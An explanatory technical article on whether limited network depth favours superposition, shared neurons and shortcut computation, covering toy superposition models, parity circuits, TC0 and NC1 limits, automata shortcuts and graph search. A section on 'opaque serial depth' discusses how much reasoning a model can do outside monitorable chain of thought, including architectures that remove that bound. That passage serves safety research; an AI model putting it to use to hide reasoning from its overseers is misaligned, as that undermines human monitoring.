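# Does limited depth favour entangled features and shortcut computation in neural networks?

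## The question and the ideas it rests on

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple fixed function to every sum. The results are the input to the next layer. Pareschi (2026), in *From Horner's rule to neural networks*, writes this as

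$$z_k = \sigma(W_k z_{k-1} + b_k),$$

where $z_{k-1}$ is the list that enters layer $k$, $W_k$ contains the weights, $b_k$ shifts the sums up or down, and $\sigma$ is the fixed function. A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. No one sets the weights by hand. Training starts from random values and adjusts them, over and over, so that the network makes smaller errors on a body of examples.

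A *neuron* is one of the units that produce these numbers, and the number it produces is its *activation*. *Width* is the number of neurons in a layer, which limits how many quantities the network can carry at once. *Depth* is the number of layers that the network applies one after another. Each layer can build new quantities out of earlier ones, so a network with five layers can do this only five times, however wide the layers are.

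A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents or computes, such as "this text is French". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give examples in *Toy Models of Superposition*, from curves and dog heads in image networks to individual famous people, but say they are not confident in any single definition.

A network of fixed depth can perform only a limited number of sequential steps on any one input. The question is whether that limit affects the features and computations the network learns. A network with too few layers might learn features that are only approximately right, represent several of them with the same neurons, and use shortcuts in place of step-by-step procedures. Perhaps this even lets it compute more with the layers it has. Researchers developed most of the relevant theory for limited width, so it matters whether each result concerns width or depth.

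### Depth in a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, whose layers differ slightly from the plain ones above. Each position in the text has a vector, called the *residual stream*, and every layer takes this vector as input and adds its result to it. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which holds the neurons. So a transformer has two widths that can be too small: the number of dimensions in the residual stream and the number of neurons in each MLP.

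Because layers add to the residual stream rather than replace it, an early layer's result can reach the output directly. *A Shallow Perspective on Deep Neural Nets* redraws the whole network with its blocks side by side, each connecting the input directly to the output. A hundred-layer model can take up to a hundred steps in sequence, but nothing in its design forces it to, so the number of layers is a poor guide to how much serial work a trained model does.

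The longest chain of steps a transformer can carry out in a single pass is about as long as its stack of layers, which is short compared with the amount of work each layer does in parallel. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, whom *Opaque serial depth* cites, calls today's transformers "wide but shallow". When a problem needs a longer chain, the model has to write intermediate results as text, its chain of thought, and read them back in. *Testing for parallel reasoning in LLMs* points out that it is harder to predict how much a model can do in parallel at one position.

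### Three features in two dimensions

A layer's activations are a list of $m$ numbers, or a point in $m$-dimensional space. Elhage and colleagues treat a feature as a direction in that space. When the feature is present, the activations move along its direction, and the distance gives the feature's strength. A later layer can read the feature by taking a dot product, which measures how far the activations extend along that direction. If all the directions are at right angles, reading one feature picks up nothing from the others. But an $m$-dimensional space has room for only $m$ directions at right angles. *Superposition* means representing more than $m$ features by using directions that are not all at right angles.

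The smallest case that shows how this works has three features in a plane. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colours as the features. Red is the vector $(1, 0)$, green is $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and blue is $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. Each vector has length 1, and any two are 120 degrees apart, with a dot product of $-0.5$. To store a combination of colours, the network adds the vectors of the active features. To read it back, the network takes the dot product of the sum with each vector and applies a ReLU.

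| Active features, each at strength 1 | Dot products (red, green, blue) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| red and green | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| red, green and blue | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the readings are exact. The overlap does cause *interference*, meaning that red disturbs the readings of green and blue, but the disturbance is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero. With two features active, each lowers the other's reading, and both read 0.5 instead of 1. With all three active, the arrows cancel, and the stored point is the same as when no colour is active. No decoder can then distinguish these two cases, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes of this example.

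The halved readings are partly due to the simple readout. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that the stored point still uniquely determines the colours' strengths as long as at most two are active, so a better decoder could recover them. When all three are active, the point no longer contains enough information to do this. For example, a dark red with red at one third and the others at zero is stored at the same point as a salmon with red at 1 and green and blue at two thirds.

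Whether the triangle is the better arrangement depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each feature is either absent or at strength 1, and is active with probability $p$, independently of the others. The alternative is to give each of two features its own dimension and always read the third as absent, which has an expected squared error of $p$. The triangle makes no error unless at least two features are active, and its expected squared error is $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, the triangle's error is about 66 times smaller. If each is active on half of them, the triangle does slightly worse. Superposition therefore reduces error when features are *sparse*, meaning that only a few are active on any one input.

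Elhage and colleagues showed that networks learn such arrangements during training. They generated synthetic inputs in which each feature was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. They then trained a network to reconstruct the features after passing them through a narrow layer, with more weight on the more important ones. In one experiment, 20 features had to pass through 5 dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented the 5 most important at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it also stored others, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in other shapes. A network without the ReLU never did this at any sparsity, because every overlap reduces accuracy when there is no ReLU to filter out the errors. With many equally important features, the solutions included triangles,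 tetrahedra and pentagons. For three equally important features in a plane, the best layout is an equilateral triangle.

This result is about storage, because the network was given the features and only had to pass them through a bottleneck. Elhage and colleagues also thought it very unclear how much of the behaviour carries over to real networks.

### What "entangled" and "shortcut" can mean

People call networks entangled for at least three reasons, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

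Sometimes they mean that feature *directions* overlap, as in the triangle. Reading one feature then picks up traces of others.

Sometimes they mean that features share neurons. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is *polysemantic*. Overlapping directions can produce such neurons, but so can other things. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features each start with their own neuron, and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other. Polysemantic neurons also appear in small models that have more than enough neurons for their features. Sharing does more harm when the shared neurons perform the computation. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) describes networks that compute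 each logical feature through its own set of neurons, where the sets overlap and the computations interfere with one another. Such sharing can let a layer compute more new features than it has neurons, as *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves for logical ANDs. How polysemantic the neurons of large models are is disputed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that most of them have one main function.

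Sometimes the complaint is also about *functions*, when no one can change one behaviour of the network without disturbing another. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, imagine an image generator in which the neurons that change hair colour also change the foliage in the background. Their evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw a single picture by mapping a pixel's coordinates to its colour, so every neuron's behaviour can also be viewed as a picture. They compared a skull-drawing network produced by open-ended evolution with networks that they trained in the usual way to draw the same skull. The outputs matched, but the trained networks were much more disorganised inside. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the disorganisation comes from optimising towards one fixed target, and do not blame a shortage of layers. They expect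 other optimisation methods to produce it too.

"Shortcut" has two meanings. A *low-depth shortcut* gets the result of a long step-by-step process in far fewer layers. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* uses the word this way when it examines how a shallow network without loops can carry out rules that seem to require sequential steps. A *spurious cue* is an easily detected property that predicts the answer in training but fails elsewhere, as when a network recognises cows by the grass under them. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reviews several examples, including cases where spurious correlations mislead language models on graph problems.

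A small task shows how a low-depth shortcut can become a spurious cue. Let $a = +1$, $b = -a$, $c = +b$ and $d = -c$, and ask for $d$. The obvious method is to substitute along the chain, one step at a time. But one can also count all the minus signs at once. There are two, an even number, so $d = +1$. *Training a Transformer to Compose One Step Per Layer* describes a model that was meant to follow such chains one step per layer, but very quickly learned to count instead. Counting is a good low-depth shortcut on chains like this one, because it gives the right answer at any length. If an irrelevant line such as $e = -a$ is added, the total count becomes a spurious cue and gives the wrong answer for $d$.

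### Three claims

Discussions of shallow, messy computation in networks tend to run together three claims:

1. Trained networks compute in this way, with approximate features, shared neurons and shortcuts.
2. Computing in this way lets a fixed number of layers do more.
3. Limited depth is the reason trained networks do it.

Networks might compute in this way without saving any depth. For example, 1,000 neurons in one layer might share the work of computing 5,000 features. A layer five times as wide could give each feature its own neuron and also finish in one step, so sharing saves 4,000 neurons but no layers.

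Even if messy computation saves depth, that would not establish why networks use it. It might save two layers in a model with forty spare layers. Training might have arrived at it because the model had too few neurons for a cleaner solution, because the messy solution was easier to find, or because the model was trained on a single fixed target, as Kumar and colleagues suspect. Showing that depth is the cause would require varying the depth while holding the other pressures fixed, and checking whether the entanglement changes. The saving might also not occur in practice. As Shi and colleagues stress, a proof that a shallow network with hand-chosen weights can perform a difficult computation does not guarantee that training will find those weights.

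Superposition alone does not support the causal claim, so linking it to depth needs a separate argument. Elhage and colleagues, who gave the existing idea its standard form in 2022, offered it as an answer to limited width. Their definition compares the number of features with the number of dimensions. In their experiments with many equal features, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features that the network learned. Later work also focuses on width. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes superposition as what networks do when they must send many features through layers of fixed dimension, and the theory that Shi and colleagues survey mainly concerns how wide a layer must be. The number of layers plays no part in the storage result.

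The argument would be roughly that a network short of depth needs more width, and that its features become entangled when the width runs out. Suppose a network has to detect sarcasm. With enough layers, it could compute the sentence's literal meaning, then the speaker's probable opinion of the situation, and then whether the two conflict, building each feature from the one before. Without those layers, it has to rely on more direct signs that it can compute in parallel, such as "great" next to bad news, an unnecessary "obviously", or a certain kind of exclamation mark. Each sign is a rough guide, so the network needs many of them at once. They fill the width of the layer, and the features start to share neurons and directions.

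That argument seems plausible, but any step in it could fail. The layer might be wide enough to hold all the rough detectors without sharing, or the network might do without the feature, as the toy models did when features were dense. A reader makes a similar suggestion in the comments on *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, wondering whether a reliance on many shallow circuits explains the fractured and entangled representations that Kumar and colleagues describe. The reader offers this as a guess, without experimental evidence.

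## What few layers can compute, and the shortcuts that stretch them

The argument from limited depth starts with a network that has too few layers for a clean solution. How often that happens depends on how many layers a clean solution needs, and many problems that look like long chains of steps need surprisingly few. Complexity theorists, who classify problems by the resources they require, studied this question for circuits decades before transformers existed.

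A *circuit* consists of gates, each taking a few values, applying a fixed operation and passing the result to other gates. The number of gates is the circuit's size, and the longest path from an input to the output is its depth. With one processor per gate, all the gates at one level can run at the same time, so the running time depends only on the depth. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) therefore defines a function's *serial depth* as the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes it. This is the minimum number of steps that must run one after another, however much runs in parallel.

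### The parity of eight bits

The *parity* of a list of bits is 1 if the list has an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The list 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 has five 1s, so its parity is 1.

One way to find this is to read from left to right and keep a running parity. The operation at each step is XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two ReLU neurons are enough for an XOR:

$$x \oplus y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+y) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1).$$

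The running parity is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Computing it one bit at a time takes seven XORs, and each depends on the result of the one before, so the network needs seven layers.

XOR is associative, so the grouping doesn't affect the result. The network can therefore combine the bits in pairs to get 1, 0, 1, 1, pair those results to get 1, 0, and combine the last two to get 1. This also takes seven XORs, but they fit into three layers.

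The quickest way does without XOR. A neuron's input is a weighted sum, so every neuron in a layer can receive the total number of 1s, $s$. What remains is a function of $s$ that alternates between 0 and 1, and eight neurons can build it:

$$p(s) = \mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2) - \dots - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-7).$$

For $s = 5$ this is $5 - 8 + 6 - 4 + 2 = 1$. One layer is enough.

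| Method | Layers for 8 bits | Neurons in each layer | Layers for 1,024 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running parity | 7 | 2 | 1,023 |
| Pairs | 3 | 8, then 4, then 2 | 10 |
| Count | 1 | 8 | 1 |

The neuron counts leave out neurons that only carry unread bits forward. Going from the running parity to pairs reduces depth but increases width, because the XORs run in parallel instead of one after another. Going from pairs to the count reduces depth further and uses fewer neurons overall, without making the widest layer any wider. But the count requires more precision. For $n$ bits, the formula subtracts terms as large as $2(n-1)$ from one another to get 0 or 1, so the network has to represent the count exactly, which takes about $\log_2 n$ binary digits. It also needs a correct weight for every count that can occur.

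Counting saves depth in a neural network because a neuron can add many inputs at once. If every gate took only two inputs, adding eight bits would take at least three levels, and counting would be no shallower than combining the bits in pairs.

### Why a fixed stack of layers falls in TC0

Complexity theorists compare circuits by how they grow with the length $n$ of the input. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) relies on three standard classes, all of which limit the number of gates to some polynomial in $n$:

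- AC0 has constant depth, with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs.
- TC0 also has constant depth, but adds threshold gates, which output 1 when at least some set number of their inputs are 1.
- NC1 has gates with at most two inputs, and its depth may grow in proportion to $\log n$.

"Constant" means that the depth, whether five or five hundred, stays the same as the input gets longer. Parity is in TC0 because threshold gates can count, but theorists proved in the 1980s that it is not in AC0. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1, because a tree of two-input gates can compute a threshold gate's output in logarithmic depth.

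William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that transformers with a fixed number of layers fall in TC0 if they store each number in at most a constant multiple of $\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of tokens (the pieces of words that the model reads). Most operations in a layer involve only one or two positions. The vector at each position has a fixed number of coordinates with about $\log n$ bits each, so it can take only polynomially many values, and a constant-depth circuit can look up the result of the operation in a table. The exception is the sum that attention takes over all $n$ positions, which threshold gates can compute in constant depth. Each layer therefore adds constant depth, so the circuit for a fixed number of layers also has constant depth.

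Changing the precision condition in either direction changes what can be proved. A number needs about $\log n$ bits to count to $n$ or to identify one of $n$ positions. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the number of bits stays fixed while the text gets longer, the transformer falls in AC0. It therefore can't compute parity on long inputs. With unlimited precision, a single number could store the whole input, so the argument for TC0 fails.

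TC0 is still a large class that includes multiplication, division and sorting. Fixed-depth ReLU networks can compute any function in it because, as *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) points out, a ReLU network can simulate any threshold circuit. Two neurons can replace a threshold gate, since for a whole-number sum $s$, the difference $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-k+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-k)$ is 1 if $s$ is at least $k$ and 0 otherwise.

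### Whether TC0 is smaller than NC1

Membership in TC0 restricts a transformer only if some problems lie outside TC0. Nearly all complexity theorists expect that some problems in NC1 do, but as of November 2026 no one had proved it. *Seeing vs. Counting* (November 2026), a paper on how models read diagrams, lists a chain of classes that begins with TC0, followed by the functions computable in logarithmic memory, and notes that no inclusion in the chain has been proved strict. NC1 lies between those first two classes, so a proof that TC0 and NC1 differ would have shown that the first inclusion is strict.

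No one had proved TC0 and NC1 equal either. In the same month, Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis (2026) wrote in *Applicative theories can count* that NC1 might still equal the counting hierarchy, a seemingly much larger class. Theorists have known since the 1990s that TC0 is smaller than the counting hierarchy, at least for circuits that one simple procedure can generate for all input lengths. A proof that TC0 equals NC1 would therefore have shown that NC1 is smaller too.

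This could change quickly, because AI systems settled many open problems in complexity theory during the autumn of 2026, though they have not yet settled this one. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) sorts OpenAI's October results in theoretical computer science into 40 groups, and the closest by title concerns circuits of depth three. On 24 November, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which concerns circuits that build polynomials by adding and multiplying. In *VP ≠ VNP*, Lance Fortnow (2026) calls it the year's most important result in the field for now, but says that it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

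Known lower bounds are closer to separating TC0 from NC1 than one might expect. A threshold circuit of depth $d$ for parity needs about $n^{1+c^{-d}}$ wires, with $c \approx 2.41$. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell proved in 2019 that the two classes would be separated if a bound of this form held for a hardest problem in NC1 for every $c$ above 1. No one had published a better constant than 2.41 by August 2026. The impossibility results below all assume that TC0 and NC1 differ.

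### Combining steps in pairs

Parity is a simple case of a *finite automaton*, a device with a fixed set of states $Q$ and a rule $\delta$ that gives the next state from the current state and the next input:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t).$$

A parity counter is an automaton with two states. Other automata track a position on a board, the most recent value written to a memory, or the configuration of a Rubik's Cube. Each automaton updates its state one input at a time, so the obvious network for $T$ inputs has $T$ layers. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* defines a shortcut as a network that computes exactly the same states but whose depth grows more slowly than $T$.

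A big enough table would satisfy that definition. With two possible inputs at each step, a table of all sequences of length 100 has $2^{100}$ entries, about $10^{30}$. A network could instead use ten layers, each looking up the effect of ten inputs at once. That takes a width of about $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ with two possible inputs at each step, but ten billion with ten. To exclude such solutions, the paper looks for shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially.

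One such shortcut works for every finite automaton. Consider a lift in a building with floors 0, 1 and 2, where "up" and "down" have no effect if there is no floor to go to. Suppose the inputs are up, up, down, up. The middle of the sequence seems impossible to process before the beginning, because the lift's floor at that point is still unknown. But the network can work out what a stretch of inputs would do from *every* floor:

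| Inputs | From floor 0 | From floor 1 | From floor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| up, up | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| down, up | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| up, up, down, up | 2 | 2 | 2 |

One layer computes the first two rows at the same time. The next layer combines them by looking up where the second row sends each result in the first. Each row maps starting states to final states, and composing maps is associative, like XOR. So the network can double the length of the stretches of input it covers each round, and 100 inputs take seven rounds. In each round, attention fetches the map for the neighbouring stretch, and the MLP composes the two maps.

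In general, the construction needs a depth proportional to $\log T$, a residual stream proportional to the number of states $|Q|$, and MLPs with about $|Q|^2$ neurons. The network follows the lift from all three floors, though only one is real, so that it doesn't have to wait for the result of earlier steps. The width depends on the number of states and stays the same as the sequence grows. A lift needs few neurons, but an automaton with a thousand states would need about a million per layer. A network short of depth would need more width here, which is consistent with the argument from limited depth, though the added neurons hold exact entries in a table.

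### Constant depth from counters and memories

A network can simulate some automata with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. One example is a train on a circular track with stations 0 to 3. "Advance" moves the train one station in the direction it faces, and "reverse" turns it round. The inputs are advance, advance, reverse, advance, reverse, advance, advance.

The train's direction at any moment depends only on whether the number of reversals so far is even or odd. One layer can find the direction at every position by counting reversals. This gives the five advances the signs $+, +, -, +, +$. The next layer adds them to get 3, so the train is at station 3. The method takes two rounds of counting whether there are seven inputs or seven thousand.

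The Krohn–Rhodes theorem, from 1965, extends this to a large family of automata. It breaks an automaton down into a cascade of simple parts, each of which receives the inputs and the states of the parts before it. *Solvable* automata need only two kinds of part: a counter that wraps around, like the train's position, and a memory that holds the last value written to it, which attention can simulate by finding the most recent write. A transformer can simulate either kind in a single layer, and the length of the cascade depends on the number of states, not on $T$. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* uses this decomposition to prove that a transformer of constant depth can simulate any solvable automaton exactly.

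The guarantee can require very wide networks. The bound on the residual stream's width grows exponentially with the number of states, and the bound on the MLPs' width grows faster still. The MLPs also widen in proportion to $T$, because a counter needs neurons for every total it might reach. These are worst-case upper limits, and particular problems can need much smaller networks. Tracking a lift's floor in a building of any height takes only two layers, if the network can also take a maximum over positions. The floor is the last boundary the lift touched, top or bottom, plus the net number of moves since, so the network has to find that last contact and then count. Even this solution needs MLPs whose width is proportional to $T$.

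### Permutations of five objects

The train problem can be split into parts because the direction can be tracked without the position. Some automata have no part that a network can compute first. The smallest group of operations with this property consists of the 60 even permutations of five objects, which are the rearrangements that take an even number of swaps. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) turns this group into a picture puzzle, in which five lines pass through a series of stages that each reroute them, and the task is to work out where every line ends up. A network can look up the composition of two permutations in a small table, so it can still solve the puzzle in logarithmic depth by combining them in pairs.

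Constant depth would be a much bigger achievement. David Barrington proved in 1986 that this problem is NC1-complete, so a constant-depth solution would give one for every problem in NC1. The proof encodes logic in permutations. Take two permutations $g$ and $h$ that give different results depending on which comes first. To represent "A and B", write the sequence

$$g,\; h,\; g^{-1},\; h^{-1},$$

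but leave out $g$ and its inverse if A is false, and leave out $h$ and its inverse if B is false. If either condition is false, what remains cancels, and the objects end up where they started. If both are true, some rearrangement is left over. That leftover can serve as an ingredient in the next AND, and so on up the circuit. Each level makes the sequence four times as long, so a circuit of depth $\log_2 n$ becomes a sequence of $n^2$ permutations. In a solvable group, the leftovers of nested sequences come from smaller and smaller sets until nothing is left. With five objects they need not shrink.

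It follows that no transformer with fixed depth, polynomial width and logarithmic precision can track five objects through arbitrarily long sequences, unless TC0 equals NC1. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input length. They proved that a transformer that repeats the same block of layers, with the same weights for every input length, can then recognise any regular language, meaning any pattern that a finite automaton can detect. It can also decide whether two points in a graph are connected. Widening a network of fixed depth by any polynomial amount leaves it in TC0, so extra width cannot replace the missing layers on long inputs. In their training experiments, the depth that models needed closely followed the theory.

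This is the only case in automata theory where a lack of depth rules out an exact solution of reasonable width. A network with such limited depth and width must get some long inputs wrong. The proof doesn't show how those errors arise inside the network, or whether its features would share neurons.

How soon the limit matters depends on how many layers each round of pairing takes. Each round doubles the number of steps covered, so using slightly fewer layers per round can greatly increase the total. A 32-layer model that needed four layers per round could do eight rounds and cover 256 steps. If it needed two, it could do 16 rounds and cover 65,536.

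### Serial depth in actual models

Results about growth reveal little about a particular model, because its number of layers and maximum input length are fixed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a network's depth by treating it as a circuit whose gates either combine two numbers, by adding or multiplying for instance, or apply a function to one number. A sum of $n$ numbers then has depth $\log_2 n$, rounded up. In a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons and one output, the hidden layers contribute 2 and 4 to the depth and the output layer contributes 3, for a total of 9.

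*Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest serial computation a model can do without producing a human-readable intermediate result, such as a word in its chain of thought. The measure is motivated by safety, because developers can monitor any reasoning the model has to write out.

For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound of $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ steps, where $T$ is the input length. Doubling the input adds only 20 steps, and the bound is 11,662 at the longest input the model accepts. The smallest Gemma 3 model has a bound of 4,490. These figures are high because adding two numbers counts as a step, and every layer contains sums over thousands of coordinates.

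Some other architectures allow much more serial depth. A recurrent network passes a state from each token to the next, so its serial depth can grow in proportion to the length of the text. A transformer that feeds its final vector back in as the next input, without turning it into a word, multiplies its depth by the number of times it does so. A model with a memory that no one can read and that persists between conversations has no bound on its serial depth. Any effect of limited depth on features should therefore be weaker in these designs, which suggests a way to test for it.

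The numbers are upper bounds, and the definition ignores how a network reaches its answer. The three parity networks compute the same function, so they have the same serial depth, even though one of them has seven layers. That depth is at most four, because three levels can add the bits and one more can turn the total into a parity. Ignoring the method is sensible for judging what an architecture could do unseen, but it means that opaque serial depth can't show whether a model took a shortcut or whether that shortcut was messy.

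### What trained transformers learned

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* also tested whether training finds such solutions, using 19 automata and small GPT-2-like transformers with 1 to 16 layers. The models received random sequences of 100 inputs and had to output the automaton's state after each one. They were trained on at most a million sequences, far too few to memorise every possible sequence.

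For every automaton, including those based on permutations of five objects, some model reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. The models had at most 16 layers, so none could have taken 100 steps one at a time. More complex automata needed deeper networks, as expected from the constructions. The success on five objects is consistent with the barrier, because seven rounds of pairing cover 100 inputs and the barrier concerns sequences of unlimited length.

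Each of these results is the best of 20 training runs. Training was unstable, and some runs lost accuracy they had already gained. The experiments show that ordinary training can find shortcuts, but not that it usually does. In the lift problem, some attention heads averaged evenly over all earlier positions, and others picked out the last contact with the top or the bottom, much as in the two-layer construction. The researchers did not work out the full mechanism and don't claim that the models implement the constructions from the proofs.

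The parity models trained on sequences in which each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, and their accuracy fell when the researchers changed that probability. A sequence of 100 fair bits almost never has more than 70 ones, so a model that counts gets practically no training on a count of 80. Training would therefore do little to correct the weights for high counts in the formula for $p(s)$ above. The researchers compared accuracy with the number of 1s in the sequence, and the errors fitted this explanation.

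Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences. Shifting the position numbers at random during training helped, but did not solve the problem. An LSTM, a recurrent network that updates a state at each step, remained perfect in both tests. So did a transformer that learned to write out the state after every input, with attention biased towards recent positions. The LSTM also did better when the training data covered only a few of the states. The shallower method needs examples of far more cases because it uses a count, which has as many values as there are positions, while a running parity has only two values, both of which appear constantly.

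A shortcut that is exact in theory can thus become a rough rule when training covers only part of its range. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* describes partly learned computational shortcuts as a source of statistical shortcuts. In the parity models, the count was still the right quantity to compute, but the table from counts to answers had gaps. In the chains of plus and minus signs described earlier, an irrelevant line made the count itself the wrong quantity.

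### Exact shortcuts and partial ones

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Belinda Li, Zifan Guo and Jacob Andreas trained or fine-tuned language models to follow a set of objects through a series of rearrangements, then examined their internals. They found that the models consistently learned one of two mechanisms. One closely resembles combining maps in pairs. The other first computes an easy property, whether the overall permutation is even or odd. For five objects, this reduces the 120 possible arrangements to 60, and a process like the pairing then picks the right one.

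The only property of a five-object permutation that a network can track separately by counting is its parity, meaning whether it is even or odd, so it is natural for training to find parity early. Parity can be computed exactly, but it gives only part of the answer. Models that relied on it tended to learn more slowly and generalise less well than those that used pairing alone. Li, Guo and Andreas could push models towards either mechanism by first training them on tasks that encouraged or discouraged the parity shortcut. Models with the same task and enough layers for a full solution could therefore learn different mechanisms, which is a reason not to assume that a trained model with a partial shortcut had too few layers.

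None of these methods needs entangled features to save depth. In the pairing method, each intermediate result is the map for a specific stretch of inputs. In the train problem, one layer computes the direction and the next computes the position. The neurons in the parity formula all respond to the same count, each starting at a different threshold, and compute nothing else. A trained network with too little width for all these quantities might still store them in overlapping directions or compute them with shared neurons. Even then, it would save layers because the composition can be regrouped or because a sum covers every position at once.

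There is good evidence that shortcuts let networks do more with a fixed number of layers, but much less that entangled features help them do so. The exact shortcuts depend on a small set of states and a rule that is the same at every step. As far as anyone knows, detecting sarcasm has neither, so a network with few layers may still have to rely on rough cues. Even when the rule is simple, there can be too many states. Pairing needs an entry for every possible state, and a Rubik's Cube has about $4 \times 10^{19}$, so a network that tracks one in few layers has to represent the states more compactly.

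## Carrying many partial answers in one vector

A network without room for a separate entry for each possible partial answer can still store several in one vector by adding their directions together. Each layer can then extend all of them at once. This is the most direct way overlapping representations might save serial steps. Researchers mostly study it on graphs, where the task is to follow edges from a node to find where it leads.

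### Eight edges in three layers

Suppose nine nodes, A to I, are joined in a row by eight edges, and a network must determine whether A leads to I. It could start a marker at A and move it along one edge per layer, which takes eight layers. Alternatively, each node can store the set of nodes it leads to, starting with itself and its direct successor. In every layer, each node looks up the furthest node in its set and adds that node's set to its own.

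| Layers applied | Marker | Set stored at A | Set stored at E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A, B | E, F |
| 1 | B | A to C | E to G |
| 2 | C | A to E | E to I |
| 3 | D | A to I | E to I |

Three layers are enough for this path, and a path of 1,024 edges would take ten layers. The network computes where E leads before it has computed whether A leads to E, just as it followed the lift from every floor in the earlier example.

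A vector can represent a set of partial answers as a sum of directions, one for each member. Merging two sets then means adding their vectors, which attention already does when it copies from one position to another. This takes one step whether the sets have two members or two hundred.

But a single row doesn't need sets. A could store only a pointer to the furthest node it has found, and each layer could replace it with that node's own pointer. Sets become useful when paths branch. If every node leads to two new ones, A leads to 511 nodes within eight steps, counting itself, and any of them might be on the way to the goal.

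### Hops along a single path

In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied the case without branches. In their task, one hop means finding the previous occurrence of the current letter and moving to the letter after it. In "baebcabebdea", the last letter is a. The previous a is followed by b, so one hop gives b. The b before that one is followed by c, so two hops give c.

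They proved that a transformer with $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers can make $k$ hops using vectors with a constant number of coordinates, however long the text. They also proved, assuming a standard conjecture about parallel computing, that the number of layers has to grow with $\log k$ unless the width grows almost as fast as $k$.

Sanford and colleagues found the same pattern in trained transformers with two to six layers, using sequences of 100 letters and up to 16 hops. Four layers handled about four hops, five handled eight and six handled 16, and the attention patterns closely matched the intermediate positions in the proof. The construction achieves this large reduction in depth without storing large sets in any vector.

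The same paper shows that a transformer can find the connected parts of a graph with a number of layers proportional to $\log D$, where $D$ is the largest distance between two connected nodes. Edges run both ways in this problem, so connected nodes can share one label instead of each storing a list. The construction still packs several messages into one vector. Attention averages their encodings, and each message appears in several places so that it survives collisions. This requires a wide vector, since the width grows with the fourth power of the number of messages. The proofs also assume that the MLP can compute any function at a position, so they limit the width of the residual stream but not the number of neurons.

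### How wide the vector must be

When edges have a direction and paths branch, two nodes can lead to the same place without leading to each other, so a shared label no longer works. $N$ nodes form $2^N$ possible sets, so a vector that can hold any one of them needs at least $N$ bits.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) uses vectors whose dimension is proportional to $N$. Its transformers perform depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then backs up, and they write down each node they visit. With $k \ge 3$ layers, such a model can look $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead before choosing a branch, so a ten-layer model can look 129 steps ahead.

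They also proved a tradeoff between depth and width. On a dense graph, a one-layer transformer can choose the next node only if its attention can deliver about $N^2$ bits to a single position. With two layers, about $N \log N$ bits per layer are enough for the whole search. For 1,000 nodes, that is roughly a million bits versus ten thousand, ignoring constants. A network that is one layer short therefore needs far more width here, as the argument from limited depth requires. The proof doesn't imply that the network's features share neurons or directions.

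Overlapping directions help when the sets are small. Specifying which nine of 10,000 nodes are in a set takes only about 101 bits, so a network could give each node a random direction in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2, and store the set as the sum of its members' directions. Without interference, the dot product of a node's direction with this sum would be 1 for a member and 0 for any other node. With nine members, interference typically shifts the result by about 0.11, and a cut-off at one half gives about two errors per million readings. With 511 members, the typical shift is 0.82, and the network would wrongly read about 27% of the absent nodes as present. Each wrongly included node would then add its own set at the next merge. A better decoder could recover larger sets.

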